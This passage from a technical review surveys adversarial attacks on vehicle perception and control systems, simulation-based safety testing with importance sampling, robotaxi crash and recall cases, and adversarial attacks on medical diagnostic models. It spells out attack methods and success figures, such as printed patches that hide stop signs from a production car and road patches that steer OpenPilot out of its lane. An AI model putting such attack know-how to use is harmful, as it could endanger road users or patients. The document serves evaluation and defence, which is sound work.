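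Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar models. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and a claimed success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, but it failed against all four cars.

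Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to be the explanation. The team rebuilt all three because nobody had released the code, and it checked the copies under the original conditions. With the originally published figures in parentheses, RP2 scored 60.5% (63.5%), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%).

The two successful combinations, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that reads both stop and speed-limit signs. All six attacks on its speed-limit reading failed. An outsider with a free detector and a printer could therefore hide a stop sign from this car model, at least at walking pace in good light, but three runs are too few to show that the attack nearly always works.

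The team estimates that its findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. It counted every car sold by all five brands, including the one it did not test, and assumed that each brand uses the same system in all its models, so the figure is better read as an upper estimate.

### Signs that the car remembers

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car and showed it an ordinary roadside sign for 1 or 3 seconds. They took the sign away, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there. A speed limit appeared on the dashboard, or a stop sign disappeared from it, as the car passed the spot. The fourth car never retained the sign.

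An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign after about 3 seconds at most. These three cars seem to store a sign with its location and delete it only after passing that place. The researchers call this "spatial memorization", and it makes hiding a sign harder because one brief detection anywhere on the approach is enough for the car to store it.

Suppose a car has 10 independent chances to detect a sign, and a patch hides the sign with probability 0.9 each time. The patch hides the sign all 10 times with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker who wants the car to register a false sign needs to succeed only once. Even a fake poster that works with probability 0.1 each time works at least once in 10 tries with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

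Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a false sign appear. Let d be the distance over which the detector normally sees the sign, divided into n equal stretches, and let fᵢ be the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. The car travels at speed v, and t is the shortest detection that fixes a sign in its memory. The car covers v × t metres in that time, so the approach contains d/(v × t) chances to memorise the sign, or k = d/(n × v × t) chances in each stretch. Then

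SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ.

RP2, tested against the detector it was designed for, hid the sign in 41.8% of frames at 0–5 metres, 10.0% at 5–10, 23.8% at 10–15, 65.4% at 15–20, 99.9% at 20–25 and 100% at 25–30, an average of 56.8%. At 30 mph with t = 1 second, k is about 0.37 and SysHA is about 15%. The 5–10 metre range, where the attack usually fails, lowers SysHA most.

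The published values are averages over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over t from 0.05 to 1 second. The table compares them with the ordinary average over frames. The "other detectors" columns give the mean result for six models that the attack was not designed for.

| Hiding attack on a stop sign | Frame average, own detector | SysHA, own detector | Frame average, other detectors | SysHA, other detectors |
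|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB's version that makes a false stop sign appear is only about a third as successful as its hiding version when judged by frames against its own detector, but at system level it scores 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding. A refinement that earlier researchers introduced for appearing attacks raised the frame average from below 70% to above 80%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

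These scores depend heavily on t, and the memory experiment shows only that t is at most one second. In the RP2 example, halving t to 0.5 seconds reduces SysHA from 15% to 2%. The formula also multiplies probabilities as if the chances were independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 10 chances in the earlier illustration had the same outcome, hiding would succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%. SysHA is therefore likely to understate the danger of a hiding attack, though a plain average over frames can overstate it badly.

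Memory does not explain all 28 failed attacks either. All six attacks on the car without a memory failed, and the only car that any attack fooled has one. Differences between the public detectors and the manufacturers' own probably explain part of the result.

The low test speed also favoured the cars. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 at 30 mph, so a car with a memory had about six times as many chances to detect the sign as it would on an ordinary street. A buyer who wants to know how such a car behaves in traffic should ask for the test to be repeated on a closed road at realistic speeds. The new test should include false signs, which the researchers did not try on the four cars and which would be the easier attack, according to their own measure.

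### Commands to stop and commands to steer

Testers of a production car can see little more than its dashboard, but in a simulator researchers can follow an error from the camera to the wheels. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, using three unmodified open-source entries (TCP, NEAT and Rails) from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving programs held in the CARLA simulator. They assumed an attacker who knows the neural network that processes the camera images, but not the software around it, and who can place a printed patch in the scene.

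The network in Rails outputs steering, throttle and brake commands directly. The attacks on TCP and NEAT targeted their waypoints, the points on the path the car should follow next. A standard PID controller converts these waypoints into steering and throttle, correcting for the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

The researchers first tried to make the car stop. For a network that predicts waypoints, they searched for the patch that minimises

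A = the sum of the squared distances from the car to each waypoint.

When this sum is close to zero, all the waypoints lie at the car's own position, so the controller has no point to drive towards. The patches made all three programs stop in the middle of an ordinary road. With TCP, an optimised patch that allowed for how colours appear in the simulator stopped the car in all three runs, while random noise and an optimised patch without that allowance had no effect. However, the researchers had switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so the tests left out the shade and glare that would fall on it outdoors.

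They then tried to steer TCP and NEAT off course, on a straight road and at a right turn. The patches fooled the networks but hardly affected the cars. On the straight road, TCP's predicted path swung left, towards oncoming traffic, while the car continued straight. If the predicted waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the planned route, both programs ignore them and steer towards the target.

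To test how strong this protection was, the researchers replaced the network's prediction with a constant left turn, and both cars still stayed in their lanes. With the rule disabled, the patch pushed TCP out of its lane. NEAT still followed the turn, probably because of how its controller works, but it left the lane when the researchers fed a constant left turn directly into the controller. For TCP, the GPS rule alone makes a steering attack impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

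The GPS rule corrects direction but not speed, so nothing in these programs overruled a false command to stop. An unnecessary stop may be dangerous on a motorway, even if it is harmless on an empty street. The protection against steering attacks also relied on ideal conditions, since the simulator supplied the route and the attacker could not interfere with GPS. Wong and colleagues note that earlier work found such rules can cause mistakes in ordinary driving. Their attacker also knew nothing about the rule. An attacker who did might look for a place where the GPS target lies in roughly the direction he wants the car to go.

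### Lane centring and early tests on real cars

Lane centring, a common driver-assistance feature, keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The usual design follows the lane lines a camera detects and has no planned route to compare them with. OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for production cars, includes lane centring. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked this feature of OpenPilot with a patch that looks like a dirty road repair.

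The first obstacle to the attack was a limit on how fast the steering can turn. OpenPilot adjusts the steering 100 times a second, by at most 0.25 degrees each time on the vehicle models in question. Even if the attack makes the system request a sharp turn in one camera frame, the steering can change by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres, so an attack that works only briefly has almost no effect.

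A sustained attack has to fool the system over many frames in a row. Once the car begins to drift right, its camera view shifts too, and a pattern computed for the centre of the lane may stop working. The researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict its position and camera view after each steering change, then optimised one pattern for the whole sequence. They could not compute gradients through the steering calculation, so they searched for a pattern that bends the detected lane lines. They limited the pattern to shades of grey darker than the real lane lines and left those lines visible.

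An attack counted as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a commonly used average for driver reaction time. That meant moving 73.5 centimetres sideways on a highway, or 28.5 centimetres on a local road. In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, taking 0.9 seconds on average, so even a fully attentive driver would usually have reacted too late.

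In a simulator, the attack made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. At a test site, a real car struck dummy obstacles in all 10 trials even though automatic emergency braking was on. For these trials, the researchers fed a recorded attack into the car's software instead of putting a patch on the road. The trials therefore show what a real car does once its lane detection has failed, but not how often a printed patch would make it fail. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had studied the same driving system and recorded the target road beforehand.

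In two older tests, production cars acted on false inputs. Tencent's Keen Security Lab made Tesla's Autopilot follow false lane lines formed by white stickers on the road, though Sato and colleagues object that the stickers were on a stretch without lane lines, where the system was not designed to work. In 2020, the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made the Mobileye camera in 2016 Teslas read it as 85, and the car's cruise control began to accelerate. The cars and software are now old, so neither test shows that today's models are vulnerable, and the car-park tests on newer models did not examine whether the cars would act on a false input.

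Both tests gave the car something false to act on. The failed attacks on the four newer cars tried to hide something real, which is harder if the car needs to see it clearly only once. Small robots also react to false lane lines. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lines onto the track of a robot that steers by a single camera. Over 10 runs, its steering departed from normal by an average of 0.27 on the robot's own scale, compared with 0.72 when an attacker broke into the software and overwrote the steering commands. The robot's controller converts the network's predictions directly into turns, with no tracker, map or second sensor to check them against.

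In the same experiments, an attack that altered every third frame on the robot's own computer produced a deviation of 0.42, but the extra calculation also cut the frame rate by 68.5%. Some steering commands were therefore late as well as wrong, and either fault could have contributed to the deviation. Delays alone had little effect on steering at the robot's speed of 1 to 2 metres per second, but a car at motorway speed travels much further between frames, so a tester can't assume that delays would matter as little there.

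### When one network does most of the driving

End-to-end systems have fewer stages that could catch an error. Sahu and colleagues tested two of them, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA. They disturbed only the camera images, by blurring them, adding ghost objects or inserting coloured strips like those that electromagnetic interference causes. Both systems also use lidar, which continued to work normally.

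The competition's driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit, 0.6 for each vehicle hit, 0.65 for each fixed object hit, 0.7 for each red light run and 0.8 for each stop sign run. When the researchers blurred every frame, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring one frame in 11, or about two a second, reduced the scores to 36 and 70. On a completed route, two collisions with vehicles would give a score of 36 (0.6 × 0.6), and running one red light would give 70. Both systems therefore drove worse even though their lidar was undisturbed, but this single route cannot show how often the same would happen elsewhere.

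A low score can result from very different failures. Under constant blurring, Transfuser covered 65% of the route but committed so many offences that it scored 0.13. Under the strongest interference on every frame, it scored 0.26 with no recorded offences, because it got stuck after about 3 metres. A buyer needs to see route completion and collisions separately.

Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts the commands its network can give, and Sahu and colleagues credit it with limiting the damage. The controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time after 74% of the route even without an attack. Interfuser scored a perfect 100 in three of the nine interference settings, higher than its score without interference. Because the scores vary this much for reasons unrelated to the attack, they can show a large effect, such as that of constant blurring, but cannot reliably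 rank attacks with similar effects.

The team also trained a separate network to recognise the three disturbances by comparing cameras with overlapping views and successive frames. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, but those samples contained the same three disturbances as the training data, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detector. They suggest that a car could respond to an alarm by stopping safely, but did not test this.

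A planner trained on examples can also enlarge errors in its input. Mohan, Xie and colleagues ran three such planners on a full-size Audi Q8 at road junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Each planner received 97 numbers describing the car's motion, its position in the lane and the 10 nearest road users, and predicted the car's path. With accurate numbers, the average error was below 8 centimetres. When the researchers changed every number by up to 0.05 in the most harmful direction, the end of the predicted path moved by as much as 8 metres.

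The planners never steered the Audi, so this was not a closed-loop test. The attack altered numbers inside the software, and nobody showed that a patch or laser could produce the same changes. The limit of 0.05 also allows physical changes of different sizes, depending on which number is altered. The attack could shift a neighbouring car's recorded position by up to 5 centimetres, but if the team measured lane curvature per metre, as is usual, it could turn a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Part of the large error may come from the planner responding correctly to a false bend.

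### Which stages absorb an error

A later stage can correct a mistake if it has information that contradicts the mistake and that the attacker hasn't altered. Trackers and sign memories keep earlier detections, so they can fill in a sign that the camera briefly loses. They have no comparable information for rejecting a false sign, and a memory may preserve one until the car has passed it. A GPS rule can use the route to overrule a wrong turn, but it doesn't prevent an unnecessary stop. Another sensor could in principle contradict a false camera image, but the end-to-end systems failed even with working lidar, so the software must also use the information well.

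Some stages slow the error down without correcting it. A steering limit makes a one-frame error negligible, but the car still leaves its lane if the error lasts for a second. An attentive driver can see the road directly but needs time to react, and the road patch took effect before a driver could react. Emergency braking was on in the trials with dummy obstacles but did not prevent the collisions.

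A tester can use these differences to choose the hardest fair test for each safeguard. That test is a false sign for a sign memory, a lasting error for a steering limit, and a command to stop for a route check. A manufacturer that tests a sign memory only with hidden signs has tested only the attack that the memory is best at defeating.

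## Searching for dangerous traffic situations that no attacker causes

Most dangerous traffic situations arise without an attacker. For example, a parked van hides a child, or a driver swerves into a gap that is too short. The deadly situations are so rare that waiting for them to occur during test drives would take years. Developers can instead use search algorithms to find them in a simulator, and a statistical correction can turn the results into a crash rate.

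### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much test driving would show that autonomous cars kill no more often than human drivers do. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Let R be the probability that a car covers one mile without a fatal failure. If the miles are independent, it covers n miles without one with probability Rⁿ. After n clean miles, the confidence C that the car is at least as reliable as R is

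C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R).

For the human rate, R is 1 − 0.0000000109, and ln(R) is almost exactly −0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.0. Dividing the second logarithm by the first gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a developer would have to record about 96 deaths, which is (1.96 ÷ 0.2)². At the human death rate, recording that many would take 8.8 billion miles. Testing how often less serious events happen takes less driving. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a vehicle matches them.

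Fleets have grown since 2016. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2025), the US vehicle safety regulator, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week. At that pace, 275 million miles take a little over two and a half years, but the software changes much faster. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), one Waymo release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and its replacement began to arrive on 5 November, about seven weeks and 14 million miles later. Miles driven on older software are evidence about a new release only if the two behave alike, and the September release had a fault around school buses that earlier ones had not shown.

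### How a search finds a crash

The tester first describes a family of situations with a few numbers. If another car cuts in from the next lane, the numbers might be the gap it leaves, its speed and how quickly it changes lane. The simulator runs the driving software through one combination of values and scores how close the run came to a crash. A common score is the shortest time to collision during the run:

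time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed.

A car that cuts in 20 metres ahead while travelling 5 metres per second slower scores 4 seconds. With a gap of 10 metres, it scores 2 seconds. The algorithm compares the scores and picks the next combination to test, usually one close to the most dangerous so far. Occasionally it picks a very different one, so that it doesn't use all its runs on one kind of danger. It repeats this until it finds a crash or runs out of computing time.

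If the score recorded only whether the car crashed, nearly every run would score the same and the algorithm would have little to guide it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually learns from rewards and penalties which ones work best. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) lists sparse rewards, such as a crash-only score, among the weaknesses of this method for driving. It uses risk fields, which measure danger continuously, to give fuller guidance.

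The cut-in search sets the values once, at the start of each run. Adaptive stress testing lets the algorithm interfere at every step. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it on a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. A run is a sequence of disturbances, x₁ to x_T, such as small changes in a pedestrian's pace or errors in a sensor reading. The search tries to

maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), subject to the run ending in a failure.

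Each p is the probability of that disturbance given what has happened so far. Suppose a pedestrian can end up in front of the car through either one sudden lunge, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or three slight changes of pace, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The three changes together have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the search ranks them above the lunge. The search doesn't need access to the system's internals, so a buyer can use it to test somebody else's software.

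Lee also described a differential version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A developer could use it to compare a new software release, like the one that introduced the school-bus fault, with the previous release.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, found more likely failures than an older tree search, and did so more efficiently. However, the network had to be retrained from scratch for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed that restriction and tested the new version on a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses the road.

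The search results were not always useful. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search tended to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and often the same type repeatedly. For example, if a pedestrian steps out one metre in front of a moving car, the car will hit her however good its software is. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward produced a wider range of failures. A buyer who receives a list of 500 failures should ask how many different kinds it contains and how many a careful driver would have avoided.

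### Turning crashes into a rate

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs of ordinary traffic, and 1% of these cut-ins end in a crash. The true crash rate is then one per million runs, so a tester who simulates ordinary traffic needs about 50 million runs to see 50 crashes.

The tester can save time by staging a cut-in in half the runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 5,000 then contain a cut-in and about 50 end in a crash. Dividing 50 by 10,000 gives a crash rate of 0.5%, which is 5,000 times too high because it mostly reflects how many cut-ins the tester staged.

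Importance sampling corrects for that decision. It gives each run a weight W, the probability of the run in real traffic, p(x), divided by its probability in the test, q(x):

P(fail) ≈ (1/n) × the sum over all n runs of A(xᵢ) × W(xᵢ), with W(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x).

A(x) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. A cut-in has a probability of 0.0001 in traffic and 0.5 in the test, so each run with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0002. With 50 crashes in 10,000 runs, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, which is correct. Its 95% confidence interval is about 28% either way.

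The method works badly if the tester has guessed wrong about which situations are dangerous. A run without a cut-in has a weight of about 2, so one crash in such a run would add 2 ÷ 10,000 to the estimate, 200 times as much as all the cut-in crashes combined. The estimate can therefore look stable for thousands of runs and then jump when one such crash occurs.

The estimate is right on average only if q(x) is above zero for every situation that can occur in traffic and end in a crash. If the test never produces one of those situations, the sum omits the crashes it causes, and the estimate comes out too low with no sign that anything is missing. Accurate real-world frequencies matter just as much. If cut-ins actually happen in 1 run in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate.

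### Traffic trained to be dangerous

Real traffic has many vehicles that can act many times a second, so nobody can choose a good q by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose it. Most of the time, the other vehicles in their simulator follow patterns from recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of these vehicles more likely to do something dangerous.

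The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its manoeuvres. If a real driver would cut in with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the network raises that to 1 in 10, each such cut-in contributes a factor of 0.01. Manoeuvres that the network leaves at their natural probability contribute a factor of 1.

Almost every moment of driving is uneventful, which makes such a network hard to train. Feng and colleagues estimated the risk of a crash within a short period, such as the next second, and discarded the moments with no risk. In a simple trial that rewarded the network for causing crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an identical one trained on all the data made no progress.

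To estimate the crash rate, the researchers instead rewarded the network for making the estimate less variable. Some versions trained the network on runs that it was steering itself. These versions caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Buyers should therefore not assume that a test that causes more crashes gives a better estimate.

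In the basic experiment, on 400 metres of a two-lane highway, the simulated car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs with the trained traffic and in 1.58 of every 10 million with ordinary simulated traffic. An unweighted count from the trained traffic would have overstated the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000, but after weighting, the two results agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic, so that method needed 190 million runs. The table shows how many runs each method needed for this precision.

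| Test by Feng and colleagues | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

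For the last two rows, a Lincoln running Autoware drove around real test tracks among virtual vehicles. The figures of 25 million and 21 million ordinary tests are calculations, because nobody ran those tests on a track. Since the other vehicles existed only in software, the trials provide little evidence about whether the car's lidar would have detected real ones.

The traffic model covered moving vehicles and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues say it could be extended to weather and other conditions with enough recorded data. The current crash rate applies only to a car in the traffic they modelled. A later section covers when simulator results hold on real roads.

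### Crashes that could not happen

In one of the crashes from the simple trial, a car cut in ahead of the test car, another moved over from the left rear and a third accelerated from the right rear, and the three boxed it in. None of these moves is strange, but if each had a natural probability of 1 in 1,000 at that moment and the drivers acted independently, all three would coincide once in a billion such moments. In an unweighted list, this crash is one failure, the same as an everyday rear-end collision.

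Some simulated behaviour is physically impossible. In the cut-in example, suppose that in 20 of the 50 crashes the other car changed lanes faster than any real car can. Those crashes have a true probability of zero, so they should get zero weight, which lowers the estimate from 1.0 to 0.6 crashes per million runs. Weighting removes them only if p(x) is zero for them. If the traffic model wrongly gives them a positive probability, the weighted crash rate will be too high.

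The usual remedy is to restrict what other road users can do. In their simple trial, Feng and colleagues let the surrounding vehicles accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 4. This prevents absurd behaviour but also rules out emergency braking, in which cars often slow down about twice as quickly. Tight limits can therefore hide real dangers, and someone has to judge which behaviour is too far-fetched to include.

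Recent work generates dangerous situations in other ways. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) uses a large language model to look for critical situations, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses adversarial training to prepare driving software for rare ones. A language model may propose situations that no engineer thought of, but a plausible description doesn't provide a reliable probability that the situation will occur. Crashes found this way therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often, unless someone estimates the frequencies separately.

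Developers can also replay real crashes, which avoids impossible behaviour at the start of the scene. For *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo collected every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 and simulated how its software would probably have performed in most of them. The simulator still had to predict how other road users would react to a car that behaved differently. Because the collection contained only crashes from ordinary traffic, it could not reveal mistakes peculiar to driving software, such as setting off again after a collision when the car has misjudged where it was hit.

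### The Cruise crash

A robotaxi braked too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the event from an investigation commissioned by the operator, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. A human driver in the next lane struck the pedestrian, and the impact threw her towards the robotaxi's lane. She entered it about 21 feet ahead of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the car sent its braking command only half a second later and struck her at 18.6 mph.

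The Cruise car stopped with the woman underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes this to the software misclassifying the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to leave the traffic lane.

A search could have generated both parts of this event, but an ordinary one probably wouldn't have. If the simulated drivers never hit pedestrians, q(x) is zero for the first impact. And a search for crashes normally ends the run at the crash, which is when the dragging began. To test for dragging, the tester would have to start some runs just after a collision, vary the person's position and the point of impact, and count any further movement of the car as a failure. This search would need few parameters, but the tester would have to think of it beforehand.

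Cruise did something similar afterwards, spending about three weeks reviewing its driving data and running extensive simulations of comparable circumstances. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of test driving would have a 1% to 10% chance of including such a case, but a fleet driving 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would meet one every 5 to 50 weeks. Koopman notes that Cruise staff had used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through the first impact. Testers who judge cases the same way when setting the limits of a search will exclude some that a large fleet meets every year.

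Cruise recalled the software in all 950 driverless vehicles. NHTSA closed the related investigation in January 2025 because Cruise had ceased operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The data included 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which were collisions. Conflicts that end without contact are good starting points for a search because a tester can slightly vary the recorded speeds and distances to see which conflicts become collisions.

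Reproducing the faults behind two other Cruise recalls would have required different simulator features. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes software that could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles, such as bendy buses, would move. A search would find this fault quickly if its simulated traffic included such vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes unexpected braking when other road users follow very closely, partly because their closeness made the sensors less precise. A search can easily vary the distance to the car behind, but a simulator that gives the planner perfect positions would never reproduce the fault.

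### Waymo near schools and in floods

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near her school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

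A search can represent this situation with a few numbers, including the child's speed, the position of the stopped vehicle and the moment she appears. Deciding whether the result is a failure of the car is harder. Waymo's comparison takes the car's speed as given and evaluates how well it braked. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes about the same distance as stopping from 16, because 17² − 6² is 253 and 16² is 256. A car that began the same braking at the same spot from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. A search that keeps the approach speed fixed might therefore classify the collision as unavoidable, while one that varies the speed could show when the car should slow down. NHTSA's investigation covers how the car is meant to behave near schools, including its speed.

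Another Waymo recall involved no other road user. NHTSA (2026) reports that the software might slow down for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. A search that varies only the movements of other vehicles would never find this fault. A tester could add the depth and extent of the water to the search, but the simulator would also have to reproduce how a flooded road appears to the sensors.

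The school-bus failures are the hardest to attribute to chance, because school buses stop on a predictable schedule. US states generally require drivers to wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as obstructing the bus.

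Waymo counted 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. The company says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so the fault appeared in only a small share of encounters, although not every violation leads to a citation.

In a simulator, every run could be such an encounter. If one in 1,000 went wrong, 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Waymo could also have compared the new release with the previous one in the same runs, as in Lee's differential version. But the search would have needed a rule against passing the bus, because a car that creeps past, well clear of any child, scores as safe on time to collision.

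ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo as saying that, in another incident, its car had approached from an angle at which neither the bus's lights nor its stop sign was visible. A search could vary that angle too, provided that the simulator computes what is visible to each sensor.

The software update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A search confined to the driving software could not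 have found this failure. The tester would have to include the remote worker in the system being tested and treat a wrong answer as one of the disturbances, with a probability taken from records of real calls.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. Most of the school-bus incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo finished the update, and the agency wants to know what caused them. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March 2026. The query was still open in early December.

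## Testing diagnostic models with altered medical images

Hospitals take X-rays and retinal photographs in standard positions, so an attacker who alters them doesn't have to allow for the changing angles and light that complicate attacks on road signs. Partly for this reason, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that medicine might be unusually vulnerable, and they tested the idea on three diagnostic tasks.

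### Three tasks and six sets of images

The team trained one model to find diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina) in photographs of the eye, another to find a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and a third to find melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. For each model, the team started with ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images.

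One attack changed all the pixels slightly, using the step-by-step white-box procedure described in the first section. The other covered part of the image with a visible adversarial patch that worked on any image. For the black-box versions, the team computed each attack on a separately trained copy of the network and transferred it to the target. As a control, the team used an ordinary patch made from the real image that the model had most confidently assigned to the class the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of images each model classified correctly.

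| Images used by Finlayson and colleagues | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small pixel changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small pixel changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

The black-box attacker had a large advantage because the substitute model had the same architecture as the target. An attacker who guessed the wrong architecture would probably do worse.

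The ordinary patch also did more damage than the table shows. On the chest X-rays, it lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) fell from 0.937 to 0.539. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5. The model could barely tell sick patients from healthy ones, and accuracy probably fell so little because most of the images were healthy.

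*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) reports that attackers could also manipulate diagnoses at will by making small pixel changes to the same three types of image.

### Who would bother?

Finlayson and colleagues identified fraud as a motive for attacking diagnostic models. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate of the cost of medical fraud in 2011 was as high as $272 billion. Doctors' pay often depends on the diagnosis they record, and insurers ask for test results as proof. The team expected insurers to start asking for an algorithm's confirmation too, which would let anyone who could secretly influence the algorithm influence the payment.

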